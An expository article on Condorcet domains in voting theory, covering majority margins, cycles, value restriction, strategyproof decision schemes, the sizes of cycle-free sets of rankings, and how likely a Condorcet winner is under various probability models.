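# Condorcet domains: voting rules on profiles that have a Condorcet winner

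## Majority margins, Condorcet winners and the domain they define

In social choice theory, a Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued in 1785 that a voting rule should elect such an alternative whenever one exists. Sometimes none exists, because majorities can form a cycle in which most voters prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. The Condorcet domain is the set of all collections of ballots that have a Condorcet winner. Many theorists study voting rules on this set alone, and their results differ sharply from those that hold when every collection of ballots is allowed.

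### Voters, rankings and margins

There are n voters and m alternatives, with both numbers fixed. Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A string of letters stands for a ranking, so abc is the ballot of a voter who likes a best and c least. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. It records who cast which ballot, so if two voters who disagree trade ballots, the profile changes. There are m! possible rankings (six for three alternatives) and (m!)^n possible profiles.

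For two alternatives x and y, the majority margin is

g(x,y) = (number of voters who rank x above y) − (number of voters who rank y above x).

If the margin g(x,y) is positive, x beats y head to head, and if it is zero, the two tie. Since g(y,x) = −g(x,y), one number per pair is enough. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, draw these margins as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, labelled with the margin.

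Here is a profile of 19 voters and three alternatives.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | abc |
| 4 | acb |
| 2 | bac |
| 4 | bca |
| 6 | cba |

Seven voters rank a above b (the 3 abc voters and the 4 acb voters), and the other 12 rank b above a. So b beats a, and g(b,a) = 12 − 7 = 5. The same method gives the margins for the other two pairs.

| Pair | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| b against a | 12 to 7 | g(b,a) = 5 |
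| c against a | 10 to 9 | g(c,a) = 1 |
| c against b | 10 to 9 | g(c,b) = 1 |

Alternative c beats both of its rivals, each time by a single vote.

Margins contain less information than the profile they come from. In the 19-voter profile, 7 voters rank a first, 6 rank b first and 6 rank c first. Suppose one abc voter switches to bac and one cba voter switches to cab. The first switch moves one vote from a to b in their pairwise comparison, and the second moves one back. The comparisons with c don't change, so all three margins stay the same. But b now has 7 first places and a has 6, so the winner under Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, changes from a to b. The Plurality winner therefore can't be determined from the margins alone. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (Ding, Holliday and Pacuit, 2025) calls a rule margin-based if its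 outcome depends only on the margins. The Borda rule, which awards points for every position in a ranking, is margin-based. Whether a profile has a Condorcet winner also depends only on the margins.

The margins in any one profile are either all odd or all even. If k of the n voters rank x above y, then n − k rank y above x, and so

g(x,y) = k − (n − k) = 2k − n.

Since 2k is even, the margin is odd when n is odd and even when n is even. The margins above, with 19 voters, are 5, 1 and 1, all odd. Zero is even, so no two alternatives can tie when n is odd. When n is even, ties are possible, and any nonzero margin is at least 2 in size. This will matter a good deal for the theorems.

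This shared parity is the only restriction on the margins if the number of voters can vary. McGarvey proved in 1953, as Brandt, Dong and Peters recall, that every assignment of same-parity margins to the pairs comes from some profile. With only three voters, for example, a cycle in which every margin is 3 is impossible, because each voter would need a cyclic ranking.

### Condorcet winners, ties and cycles

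An alternative x is the Condorcet winner of a profile if g(x,y) > 0 for every other alternative y. A profile has at most one Condorcet winner. If two different alternatives x and y were both Condorcet winners, g(x,y) and g(y,x) would both be positive, which is impossible because g(y,x) = −g(x,y).

In the 19-voter profile, c is the Condorcet winner, but Plurality elects a, which has the most first places, and Borda elects b. A Condorcet winner need not be any voter's first choice. If three voters have the rankings adbc, bdca and cdab, then d beats each of the others by 2 to 1.

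A looser definition allows ties. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, call x a weak Condorcet winner if g(x,y) ≥ 0 for every other y, and a strong Condorcet winner if every inequality is strict. A weak winner need not be unique. If two voters rank abc and two rank bac, then a and b tie with each other and both beat c, so both are weak winners and neither is a strong one. Removing a single voter can also leave a profile with no weak winner. In an example from the same survey, two voters rank abc, one ranks bca and one ranks cab. Alternative a is a weak winner because it beats b by 3 to 1 and ties with c, but if one of the abc voters is removed, no weak winner remains. For odd n the two notions coincide because ties cannot occur. Without an adjective, "Condorcet winner" means the strong kind.

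The three voters who remain in that example form the classic majority cycle:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | c | a |
| c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So g(a,b) = g(b,c) = g(c,a) = 1, and there is no Condorcet winner because every alternative loses to one of the others. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each ballot is consistent. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) traces the discovery of such cycles to pages 56 to 61 of Condorcet's 1785 treatise on voting.

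Majority cycles can occur even when every majority in the cycle is large. Zwicker's *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (2016) gives an example with ten voters and ten alternatives. The first voter ranks the alternatives in alphabetical order, and each later voter takes the previous ballot and moves its bottom alternative to the top. Whichever alternative is in office, there is another that nine of the ten voters prefer. A different nine would then vote to replace that one, and so on without end.

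A profile can have a Condorcet winner even when some of its majorities form a cycle. Adding a fourth alternative d at the top of all three ballots in the table gives the rankings dabc, dbca and dcab. The majorities among a, b and c still form a cycle, but d beats all three unanimously, so d is the Condorcet winner. With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, however, a Condorcet winner exists exactly when the majorities do not form a cycle. There are only three pairwise comparisons, so if no alternative wins two of them, each wins exactly one and the majorities form a cycle.

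### The Condorcet domain as a set of profiles

For fixed sets of voters and alternatives, the Condorcet domain is the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner. It includes the 19-voter profile but not the three-voter cycle. Because the winner is unique, the domain splits into m separate parts, one for each alternative that could win. Membership is easy to check by computing the margins and looking for an alternative that beats all the others.

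The domain can be counted by hand in the smallest interesting case, three voters and three alternatives. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and those without a Condorcet winner are easiest to count. With three voters there are no ties, so such a profile must have a majority cycle, and a cycle on three alternatives can run in only two directions.

In the cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each result needs at least two votes, so the three results need at least six in total. No ranking can agree with all three results, so each of the three voters must agree with exactly two. The rankings that do so are abc, bca and cab. If two voters held the same ranking, one of the results would lack a majority. For example, two abc voters both rank a above c, which leaves at most one vote for c over a. Each voter must therefore hold a different one of the three rankings, which can happen in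 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The opposite cycle, with rankings acb, cba and bac, gives 6 more. That leaves 216 − 12 = 204 profiles in the domain, or 94.4 percent. By symmetry, each alternative is the Condorcet winner in 68 of them.

The share of profiles that have a Condorcet winner falls as alternatives are added. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) tabulates the probability of a Condorcet winner when each voter independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. Every profile is then equally likely, so this probability equals the share.

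| Number of alternatives | Share with 3 voters | Limit for many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 84.0% | 74.9% |

The domain is a large share of all profiles when there are few alternatives, but with ten alternatives the limit is 51.1 percent. These figures are for odd numbers of voters. Ties make the domain smaller when n is even and small. For example, with two voters and three alternatives, a Condorcet winner exists only if both voters rank the same alternative first, which happens in 12 of 36 profiles.

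"Condorcet domain" can also mean a set of rankings from which an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle, as in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026). The theorems about voting rules discussed here concern the set of profiles that have a Condorcet winner. Calling the other notion a "cycle-free set of rankings" avoids confusion.

### Lotteries and the rules that produce them

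A voting rule can leave part of the decision to chance. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) defines terms for studying such rules on the Condorcet domain.

A lottery gives each alternative a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. For example, one lottery over the alternatives a, b and c gives a and b probability 1/2 each and c probability 0.

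A social decision scheme (SDS) assigns a lottery to every profile in its domain. For example, the uniform random dictatorship picks a voter uniformly at random and elects that voter's favourite. An SDS is deterministic if, at every profile, it gives probability 1 to a single alternative. One such rule is the dictatorship of voter 1, which always elects voter 1's favourite.

A mixture is a weighted average of rules, with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and are the same at every profile. The uniform random dictatorship is a mixture of the n dictatorships, each with weight 1/n. Another mixture gives weight 1/2 to the dictatorship of voter 1 and weight 1/2 to the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner with probability 1. If voter 1 is one of the abc voters in the 19-voter profile, this mixture elects a and c with probability 1/2 each.

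Any SDS that gives a lottery for every possible profile, such as plurality, Borda or random dictatorship, also gives one for every profile in the Condorcet domain. The Condorcet rule has no outcome on a profile without a Condorcet winner, such as the three-voter cycle, unless one is specified separately.

A Condorcet extension is a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and follows some other procedure when there is none. People have proposed dozens of them. Black's rule uses Borda scores when there is no Condorcet winner. The maximin rule elects the alternative whose worst margin is highest, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists, since only a Condorcet winner has all positive margins. The two rules can disagree on profiles with cycles. They are the same rule on the Condorcet domain, so no theorem about that domain can give a reason to prefer one to the other.

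The theorems rely mainly on two properties. The first, non-imposition, is very mild. An SDS is non-imposing if every alternative is elected with probability 1 at some profile in the domain. The Condorcet rule is non-imposing, since any alternative wins when all voters rank it first. A rule that elects the same alternative at every profile violates this property, as does one that always draws an alternative at random.

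An SDS has the second property, strategyproofness, if no single voter can gain by reporting a false ranking. A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator already gets the best possible outcome and nobody else has any influence. A rule that elects voter 1's bottom-ranked alternative is not strategyproof, because voter 1 can get their favorite elected by reporting their ranking in reverse.

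When outcomes are lotteries, a voter's ranking does not always determine which of two outcomes the voter prefers. A voter with the ranking abc prefers a for certain to b for certain, but whether they prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c depends on how much they like b. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch therefore compare lotteries by stochastic dominance. Lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for a voter if, for every alternative x, p gives at least as high a probability as q of electing x or something the voter ranks above x. This holds exactly when p gives at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. A rule is strategyproof if the lottery from an honest ballot is always at least as good, in this sense, as the lottery from any false one. A rule fails even if the two lotteries are incomparable, because some voter with that ranking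 and suitable utilities would gain from lying.

Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, state one more condition, that the true profile and the reported profile must both lie in the domain. Consider three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cba. The Condorcet winner is b, which beats each of the others by 2 to 1. The third voter would prefer c, and could report cab instead of cba. The reported profile would then be a three-voter cycle with no Condorcet winner, so the Condorcet rule would have no outcome. Strategyproofness on the Condorcet domain does not cover such reports. It would cover them for a Condorcet extension defined on all profiles, and whether the third voter gained would depend on the outcome the extension assigns to the cycle.

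## Restricting whole profiles versus restricting each voter's ranking

The Condorcet domain restricts whole profiles. Whether a ballot is allowed depends on the other ballots, as with the voter who could create a cycle by reporting cab instead of cba. Most research on restricted preferences instead limits each voter's ranking to the same fixed set and allows every profile made up of rankings from that set.

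The set is cycle-free if none of those profiles has a majority cycle when n is odd. Any two rankings form a cycle-free set, because the ranking that more voters submit decides every pairwise comparison. The set of all six rankings of a, b and c is not cycle-free, since it contains the three ballots of the classic cycle. *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* (Puppe and Slinko, 2024) describes cycle-free sets as those that guarantee a Condorcet winner on every subset of the alternatives, so there is still a Condorcet winner if some alternatives drop out.

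### Single-peaked rankings

The best-known cycle-free sets consist of single-peaked rankings, which the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, such as a political spectrum from left to right. A ranking is single-peaked if the voter has a favourite point on the line (the peak) and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. The definition does not restrict how the voter compares an alternative on the left of the peak with one on the right.

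With the order a, b, c on the line, the single-peaked rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. The other two, acb and cab, put b last, so a voter with either ranking prefers both ends to the middle. Here is a profile of seven voters.

| Number of voters | Ranking | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | abc | a |
| 1 | bac | b |
| 1 | bca | b |
| 2 | cba | c |

Alternative b beats a by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2, so b is the Condorcet winner, although a has the most first places.

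The seven peaks, lined up from left to right, are a, a, a, b, b, c, c, and the middle one, b, is the Condorcet winner. The middle peak wins for every odd n and any number of alternatives. If x is the middle peak and y is any alternative to its right, every voter whose peak is at x or to its left prefers x to y, because y is further from that peak on the same side. At least (n + 1)/2 voters, a majority, have such peaks. The same argument works for alternatives to the left of x. When n is even, there may be no single middle peak. For example, with one abc voter and one cba voter, every pair is tied.

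### Sen's value restriction

With three alternatives, single-peakedness means that no voter ranks the middle alternative last. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, showed that a much weaker condition, value restriction, is enough. It requires that every set of three alternatives contain one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. The alternative and the position may differ from one triple to the next.

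The condition leaves three kinds of set when there are only three alternatives.

| Restriction | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|
| Nobody ranks b last | abc, bac, bca, cba |
| Nobody ranks b first | abc, acb, cab, cba |
| Nobody ranks a second | abc, acb, bca, cba |

Li (2025) shows in *Equivalence of Connected and Peak-Pit Maximal Condorcet Domains* that, apart from relabelling the alternatives, these are the only cycle-free sets of rankings on three alternatives to which no ranking can be added without allowing a cycle.

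Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, explain why the condition works by counting ballots. Write N(abc) for the number of voters with the ranking abc, and suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The first two results mean that

N(abc) + N(acb) + N(cab) > N(bac) + N(bca) + N(cba)

N(abc) + N(bac) + N(bca) > N(acb) + N(cab) + N(cba).

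Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives N(abc) > N(cba), so at least one voter has the ranking abc. In the same way, the other two pairs of results give N(bca) > N(acb) and N(cab) > N(bac). This cycle can therefore occur only if the rankings abc, bca and cab all appear in the profile. The opposite cycle can occur only if acb, cba and bac all appear.

Forbidding voters to rank an alternative in a particular position removes one ranking from each of these two groups. For example, forbidding them to rank b last removes cab from one group and acb from the other, so neither cycle is possible.

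When there are no ties, any cycle of more than three alternatives contains a cycle of three. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and the cycle continues from z back to x. If z beats x, these three form a cycle. If x beats z, dropping y leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the step eventually leaves a cycle of three. So if no three alternatives form a cycle, there are no cycles. For odd n, the majorities then rank all the alternatives from best to worst, and the top one is the Condorcet winner.

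Conversely, if a set of rankings violates value restriction on some triple, its rankings of that triple include one of the two groups in full, and three voters with rankings from that group can produce a cycle. So a set is cycle-free exactly when it satisfies value restriction.

A set of rankings can guarantee a Condorcet winner without being cycle-free. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example, the set of all rankings that put a particular alternative c first or second. Suppose the number of voters is odd. If a majority ranks some alternative first, that alternative is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise c is the winner, because only the voters who rank a rival x first prefer x to c, and they are a minority. With four or more alternatives, the alternatives other than c can still form a cycle. The example is therefore a counterexample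 to Campbell and Kelly's statement that, for an odd number of voters, every profile drawn from a set of rankings has a Condorcet winner if and only if the set is value-restricted. Their statement is right for three alternatives, but the "only if" part fails for four or more.

This set has 2(m−1)! rankings. With four alternatives that is 12 of the 24, whereas a cycle-free set can have at most 9.

### Why the Condorcet domain is not a product set

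When each voter can choose any ranking from a fixed set, every combination of those rankings is an allowed profile, and the allowed profiles form a product set. Brandt and colleagues note that almost all earlier work on strategyproof rules for restricted preferences concerns product sets. The Condorcet domain is not a product set, as Campbell and Kelly show in a short proof.

With at least three voters, the set of profiles that have a Condorcet winner is not a product set. If all voters but one rank the same alternative x first, they form a majority, so x is the Condorcet winner whatever the remaining voter reports. Every ranking is therefore possible for every voter somewhere in the domain. A product set with this property would contain every profile, including those that have no Condorcet winner.

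Three profiles are enough to see this with three voters.

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | abc | abc | abc | a |
| Q | abc | bca | abc | a |
| R | abc | abc | cab | a |

A product set that contained P, Q and R would also contain the profile that takes voter 1's ballot from P, voter 2's from Q and voter 3's from R. That profile is abc, bca, cab, the classic majority cycle, which has no Condorcet winner. The Condorcet domain is therefore not a product set, and a voter cannot tell which ballots are admissible without knowing the other voters' ballots.

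Campbell and Kelly point out that the set of all profiles that are single-peaked for some order of the alternatives on a line is not a product set either. In the same table, profiles P and Q are single-peaked when the line runs a, b, c, and R is single-peaked when it runs b, a, c. The combined profile is not single-peaked for any order, because each alternative is last on one ballot. If the order is fixed in advance, the single-peaked profiles do form a product set, and many rules besides the Condorcet rule are then strategyproof.

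### The same rankings in different numbers

For odd n, every profile drawn from a cycle-free set belongs to the Condorcet domain. The domain also contains profiles whose rankings could produce a cycle if different numbers of voters held them. The 19-voter profile from the previous section is one example, and the table compares it with another 19-voter profile that uses the same five rankings.

| Ranking | Original profile | Redistributed profile |
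|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 1 |
| acb | 4 | 6 |
| bac | 2 | 6 |
| bca | 4 | 1 |
| cba | 6 | 5 |

Both profiles violate value restriction, since acb, bac and cba all occur in each. In the original profile, c is still the Condorcet winner. In the redistributed one, a beats c by 13 to 6, c beats b by 11 to 8, and b beats a by 12 to 7, so the majorities form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner.

Elsholtz and List give an exact test that uses the numbers. For three alternatives and odd n, compute three differences:

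- N(abc) − N(cba)
- N(bca) − N(acb)
- N(cab) − N(bac)

There is a cycle exactly when the three differences are all positive or all negative and each is smaller in absolute value than the other two combined. In the original profile the differences are −3, 0 and −2, so there is no cycle. In the redistributed profile they are −4, −5 and −6, which meet both conditions, so there is a cycle.

With three voters and three alternatives, this gap between the two kinds of restriction disappears. A profile can violate value restriction only if each voter holds a different ranking from one of the two groups, and such a profile produces a majority cycle. All 204 profiles in this Condorcet domain are therefore value-restricted. The gap exists with five voters. If three of them rank abc, one ranks bca and one ranks cab, the profile violates value restriction, but a is the Condorcet winner because a majority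 ranks it first.

### How large a cycle-free set can be

A larger cycle-free set gives each voter more ballots to choose from. How large such a set can be is an old problem. Most papers on it use n for the number of alternatives, but this report still uses m.

For a given order of the m alternatives on the line, there are 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings. We can count them by filling in a ranking from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on. There are two choices at each of the m − 1 steps, and the final alternative takes first place.

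In 1978 Johnson conjectured that no cycle-free set of rankings could be larger than the largest set single-peakedness allows. The conjecture already fails for four alternatives, where single-peakedness allows 8 rankings but Kim and Roush found a cycle-free set of 9 in 1980 (Puppe and Slinko, 2025, *Condorcet Domains*). Craven, unaware of this work, made the same conjecture in 1992, which prompted the mathematician Peter Fishburn to look for larger sets.

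Fishburn's construction, the alternating scheme, numbers the alternatives from 1 to m and imposes one restriction on each triple. If the middle number of the triple is even, nobody ranks that alternative first among the three. If it is odd, nobody ranks it last. Single-peakedness would bar the middle alternative from last place in every triple. With a, b, c and d as numbers 1 to 4, the scheme allows these nine rankings:

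abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab, dcba.

The set is cycle-free by Sen's theorem, because every triple has a restriction. Its size grows roughly like m × 2^m.

Fishburn's sets are the largest possible for four to seven alternatives, but not for eight. Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis (2023), in *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives*, used a supercomputer to show that the maximum for eight is 224, compared with Fishburn's 222. Only one set reaches it, if we count sets as the same when they differ only by relabelling the alternatives or reversing all the rankings. For nine or more alternatives, the exact maximum is unknown. The table gives the sizes reported in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, alongside the single-peaked count.

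| Alternatives | Single-peaked | Fishburn's scheme | Largest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 (maximum) |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 20 (maximum) |
| 6 | 32 | 45 | 45 (maximum) |
| 7 | 64 | 100 | 100 (maximum) |
| 8 | 128 | 222 | 224 (maximum) |
| 10 | 512 | 1,069 | 1,104 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 2,115,186 | 3,155,366 |

The set for 20 alternatives also gives the best known lower bound on how fast the maximum size grows in the long run. Two copies of it on separate alternatives can be combined by replacing a particular alternative in every ranking from one copy with each ranking from the other in turn, kept together as a block. This gives a set on 39 alternatives. It is cycle-free because in any triple with two alternatives from the block, the outside alternative never comes between them, and every other triple inherits a restriction from one of the copies. Each further replacement adds 19 alternatives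 and multiplies the size by 3,155,366. The maximum size therefore grows at least about as fast as 2.198^m, since 2.198 is the 19th root of 3,155,366. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (Zhou and Markström, 2025) cites Raz's 2000 proof that the maximum size grows no faster than some fixed number to the power m. The number of all rankings, m!, grows faster than any such power, so the share of rankings in even the largest cycle-free sets approaches zero as m increases.

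The size of a set is the number of different ballots a voter may cast, but those ballots can be very similar. In the set of 224, only four of the eight alternatives ever come first, whereas each alternative comes first in some single-peaked ranking. Faliszewski and colleagues measure how well a set covers the range of possible opinions. For every possible ranking, they count the swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to reach the closest ranking in the set, then average these counts. They convert the average to a score that is 0 for a single ranking and 1 for the set of all rankings. With six alternatives, Fishburn's 45 rankings score 0.538, while another cycle-free set with only 32 rankings scores 0.649. Across all 256,895 cycle-free sets on six alternatives to which no ranking can be added without creating a cycle (counting relabelled copies once), the correlation between size and score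 is only 0.345.

The size of a cycle-free set also does not show how many profiles have a Condorcet winner. With five alternatives, the largest such set contains 20 of the 120 rankings. Three voters choosing from it can form 8,000 profiles, less than half a percent of the 1,728,000 possible profiles. Yet 84 percent of all three-voter profiles on five alternatives have a Condorcet winner.

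## Reasons for studying only profiles with a Condorcet winner

Theorists give three main reasons for studying only the Condorcet domain. Majority rule picks a clear winner on every profile in the domain, a voting rule can be strategyproof there without being a dictatorship, and most real elections seem to have a Condorcet winner.

### A clear answer from majority rule

The argument from majority rule has two premises. The first is that in a choice between two alternatives, the one that more voters prefer should win. The second is that this holds whatever else is on the ballot. It follows that if x beats every other alternative, x should win. If some other alternative y were elected, a majority of voters would have preferred x.

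When n is odd and there is no Condorcet winner, every alternative loses to some other one. The same two premises then rule out every possible outcome. The Condorcet domain contains exactly the profiles on which they rule out all but one alternative.

One objection is that a Condorcet winner may be the favourite of few voters. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes Alaska's August 2022 special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives, which used instant-runoff voting. This method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next candidate ranked. The Republican Nick Begich had the fewest first places and was eliminated first, and the Democrat Mary Peltola won. According to the ballots, however, Begich would have beaten both Peltola and the other Republican, Sarah Palin, head to head. People who think a winner needs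 a core of committed supporters will find Begich an odd choice, and a Condorcet winner can even have no first places.

The usual reply is that first places depend on how many similar candidates are running. In Alaska, two Republicans and only one Democrat competed for them. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) discusses a similar invented election in which the candidate with the fewest first places beats both rivals head-to-head, and calls that candidate arguably the "most deserving" from a majority-rule standpoint. This reply assumes that pairwise majorities are the right standard. Someone who cares about voters' enthusiasm has a reason to reject that assumption, although rankings don't directly measure enthusiasm either.

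### The dispute with Borda

Defenders of the Borda rule reject the premise that other alternatives are irrelevant. With three alternatives, Borda gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, so an alternative's score is the total number of votes it receives in its pairwise comparisons. In the 19-voter profile, b scores 21, c scores 20 and a scores 16. The Condorcet winner c beats both a and b by one vote, while b beats a by five. The Condorcet rule uses only the winner of each comparison, and Borda's defenders think it discards information by ignoring the margin.

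The mathematician Donald Saari has made a deeper version of the complaint, about groups of voters whose ballots seem to cancel out. In the following example, six voters join an original group of three.

| Ranking | Original group | Newcomers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| acb | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bac | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| cba | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the original group, a is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The newcomers treat the three alternatives symmetrically, giving each two first places, two second places and two last places, so it seems that adding them should not change the result. The Borda result stays the same, since each alternative gains 6 points and a still leads b by one. But b now beats both a and c by 5 to 4, so b replaces a as the Condorcet winner. On Saari's view, the newcomers amount to a tie, and pairwise voting goes wrong because it splits each ballot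 into separate comparisons and discards the information about how they fit together.

Defenders of pairwise majority reply that the newcomers are not evenly split between a and b, because four of the six prefer b. They add that if c withdraws, Borda elects b, since with two alternatives it is the same as majority rule. Borda therefore elects a only because c is present, even though c loses to both of the others and comes last under Borda. The Condorcet winner does not change when a rival withdraws, because it still beats all those that remain.

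Restricting the domain does not settle this dispute, since the nine-voter profile has a Condorcet winner and the two rules still disagree on it. It does remove one of Borda's advantages. If two groups of voters have the same Condorcet winner, so does the combined electorate, because the majority margins add. The problem in the example came from a group with no Condorcet winner.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

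The argument from strategyproofness depends on a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. When there are at least three alternatives, a deterministic rule defined on all profiles is strategyproof and non-imposing if and only if it is a dictatorship.

Each condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is needed. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule is strategyproof and nobody is a dictator. With three alternatives, a majority vote between a and b that ignores c is strategyproof, but it fails non-imposition because c can never win. With at least three voters and at least three alternatives, plurality with a fixed tie-breaking rule is non-imposing and not a dictatorship, so some voter can gain from lying at some profile. The theorem does not establish how often such opportunities arise.

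With three voters and three alternatives, electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one cannot get around the theorem. When voters 1, 2 and 3 report abc, bca and cab, majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. A deterministic rule on all profiles must still elect one of the alternatives, and each choice gives one voter a reason to lie.

| Elected at the cycle | Voter who can gain | True ranking | Winner if that voter is honest |
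|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | acb | c |
| b | 2 | bac | a |
| c | 3 | cba | b |

In the first row, voter 1's true ranking is acb and the others report bca and cab, so c is the Condorcet winner and voter 1 gets only their second choice. By reporting abc, voter 1 creates the cycle and gets a, their favourite. In every row, the honest rankings have a Condorcet winner, and the voter gains by a lie that takes the profile out of the Condorcet domain.

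Anyone who wants a strategyproof, non-imposing and non-dictatorial rule for three or more alternatives must therefore give up another requirement. Letting the rule use chance helps very little, because Gibbard showed in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only strategyproof and non-imposing SDSs on the set of all profiles. Brandt and colleagues regard this result as negative too, since random dictatorships cannot compromise and never choose an alternative that every voter ranks second. The remaining option is to require strategyproofness on fewer profiles.

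Many rules are strategyproof on single-peaked profiles, and almost any sensible rule is strategyproof on the few profiles in which all voters agree, so the existence of a strategyproof rule is not enough to single out the Condorcet domain. A positive result means more on a larger domain, and it matters in practice only if the domain includes the profiles that occur. The case for the Condorcet domain therefore depends heavily on how common Condorcet winners are.

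### How likely a Condorcet winner is in theory

The standard benchmark is impartial culture, the model from the first section in which all rankings are equally likely. The table gives the figures that Harrison-Trainor collects for the odd numbers of voters between three and the limit.

| Voters | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
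| 7 | 92.5% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.4% | 77.6% |
| 15 | 91.8% | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Limit | 91.2% | 82.5% | 74.9% |

The probability falls as voters join, but it soon levels off. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, derive the limits from the fact that, with many voters, the margins behave like normally distributed variables. For three alternatives the calculation is short. Score a ballot +1 if it ranks a above b and −1 if not, and do the same for a and c. The two scores agree when a is first or last, which has probability 2/3, and disagree when a is in the middle. Their correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. Any of the three alternatives could be the winner, so the limit is

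3 × (1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π) = 0.912.

If the margins were independent, the limit would be only 3/4. It is higher because an alternative that beats one rival is probably ranked well on the ballots overall. With more alternatives there are more rivals to beat, and Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that the limit falls towards zero as alternatives are added.

A Condorcet winner is less likely when the number of voters is even, because pairwise votes can tie. With three alternatives and four voters, the probability is 44.4 percent. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) show in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that the gap between the probability for n voters and its limit has a leading term proportional to 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends on whether n is odd or even. The gap closes slowly for even n, so with three alternatives the probability is about 80 percent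 for 100 voters, compared with 91.3 percent for 101.

Nobody thinks that real voters choose rankings at random, so it helps to see how much the answer depends on the model. One alternative treats every list of vote counts as equally likely, where a list gives the number of voters who hold each ranking. Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet*, prove that for three alternatives and 2k − 1 voters, the number of lists that produce a cycle is

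(k + 3)(k + 2)(k + 1)k(k − 1)/60.

For 19 voters, k is 10 and the formula gives 2,574 lists without a Condorcet winner out of 42,504, so 93.9 percent have one. As the number of voters grows, this share approaches 15/16, or 93.75 percent, which is slightly higher than the limit under impartial culture.

The Mallows model makes voters more alike. It starts from a reference ranking and makes any other ranking less likely by a fixed factor for each swap of neighbouring alternatives needed to reach it. If the reference ranking is abc and each swap halves the probability, a voter prefers a to b with probability 2/3 and a to c with probability 16/21. Three such voters have a Condorcet winner 96.9 percent of the time. As the number of voters grows, the shares who prefer a to b and a to c approach 2/3 and 16/21. Both are above one half, so the probability that a is the Condorcet winner tends to 1.

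A third approach places voters and candidates in a space of opinions and assumes that voters prefer the candidates closest to them. The economists Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared 12 models with data from ranked ballots and found that a spatial model of this kind fitted best. For three candidates, this model produced a cycle in 5 percent of elections with 100 voters, 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000.

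Sauermann (2022) proves in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* that a Condorcet winner can be less likely than under impartial culture, so impartial culture figures are not in general a lower bound for real elections. Some writers treat them as one, and William Gehrlein, who wrote a standard book on Condorcet's paradox, argued along these lines. Suppose each voter independently has the ranking abc, bca or cab, each with probability 1/3. An alternative can then be the Condorcet winner only if a majority of voters rank it first. The probability of this is 7/9, or 77.8 percent, with three voters and less than one in a thousand with 101 voters. Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner is never less likely than this when voters are drawn independently from a common distribution.

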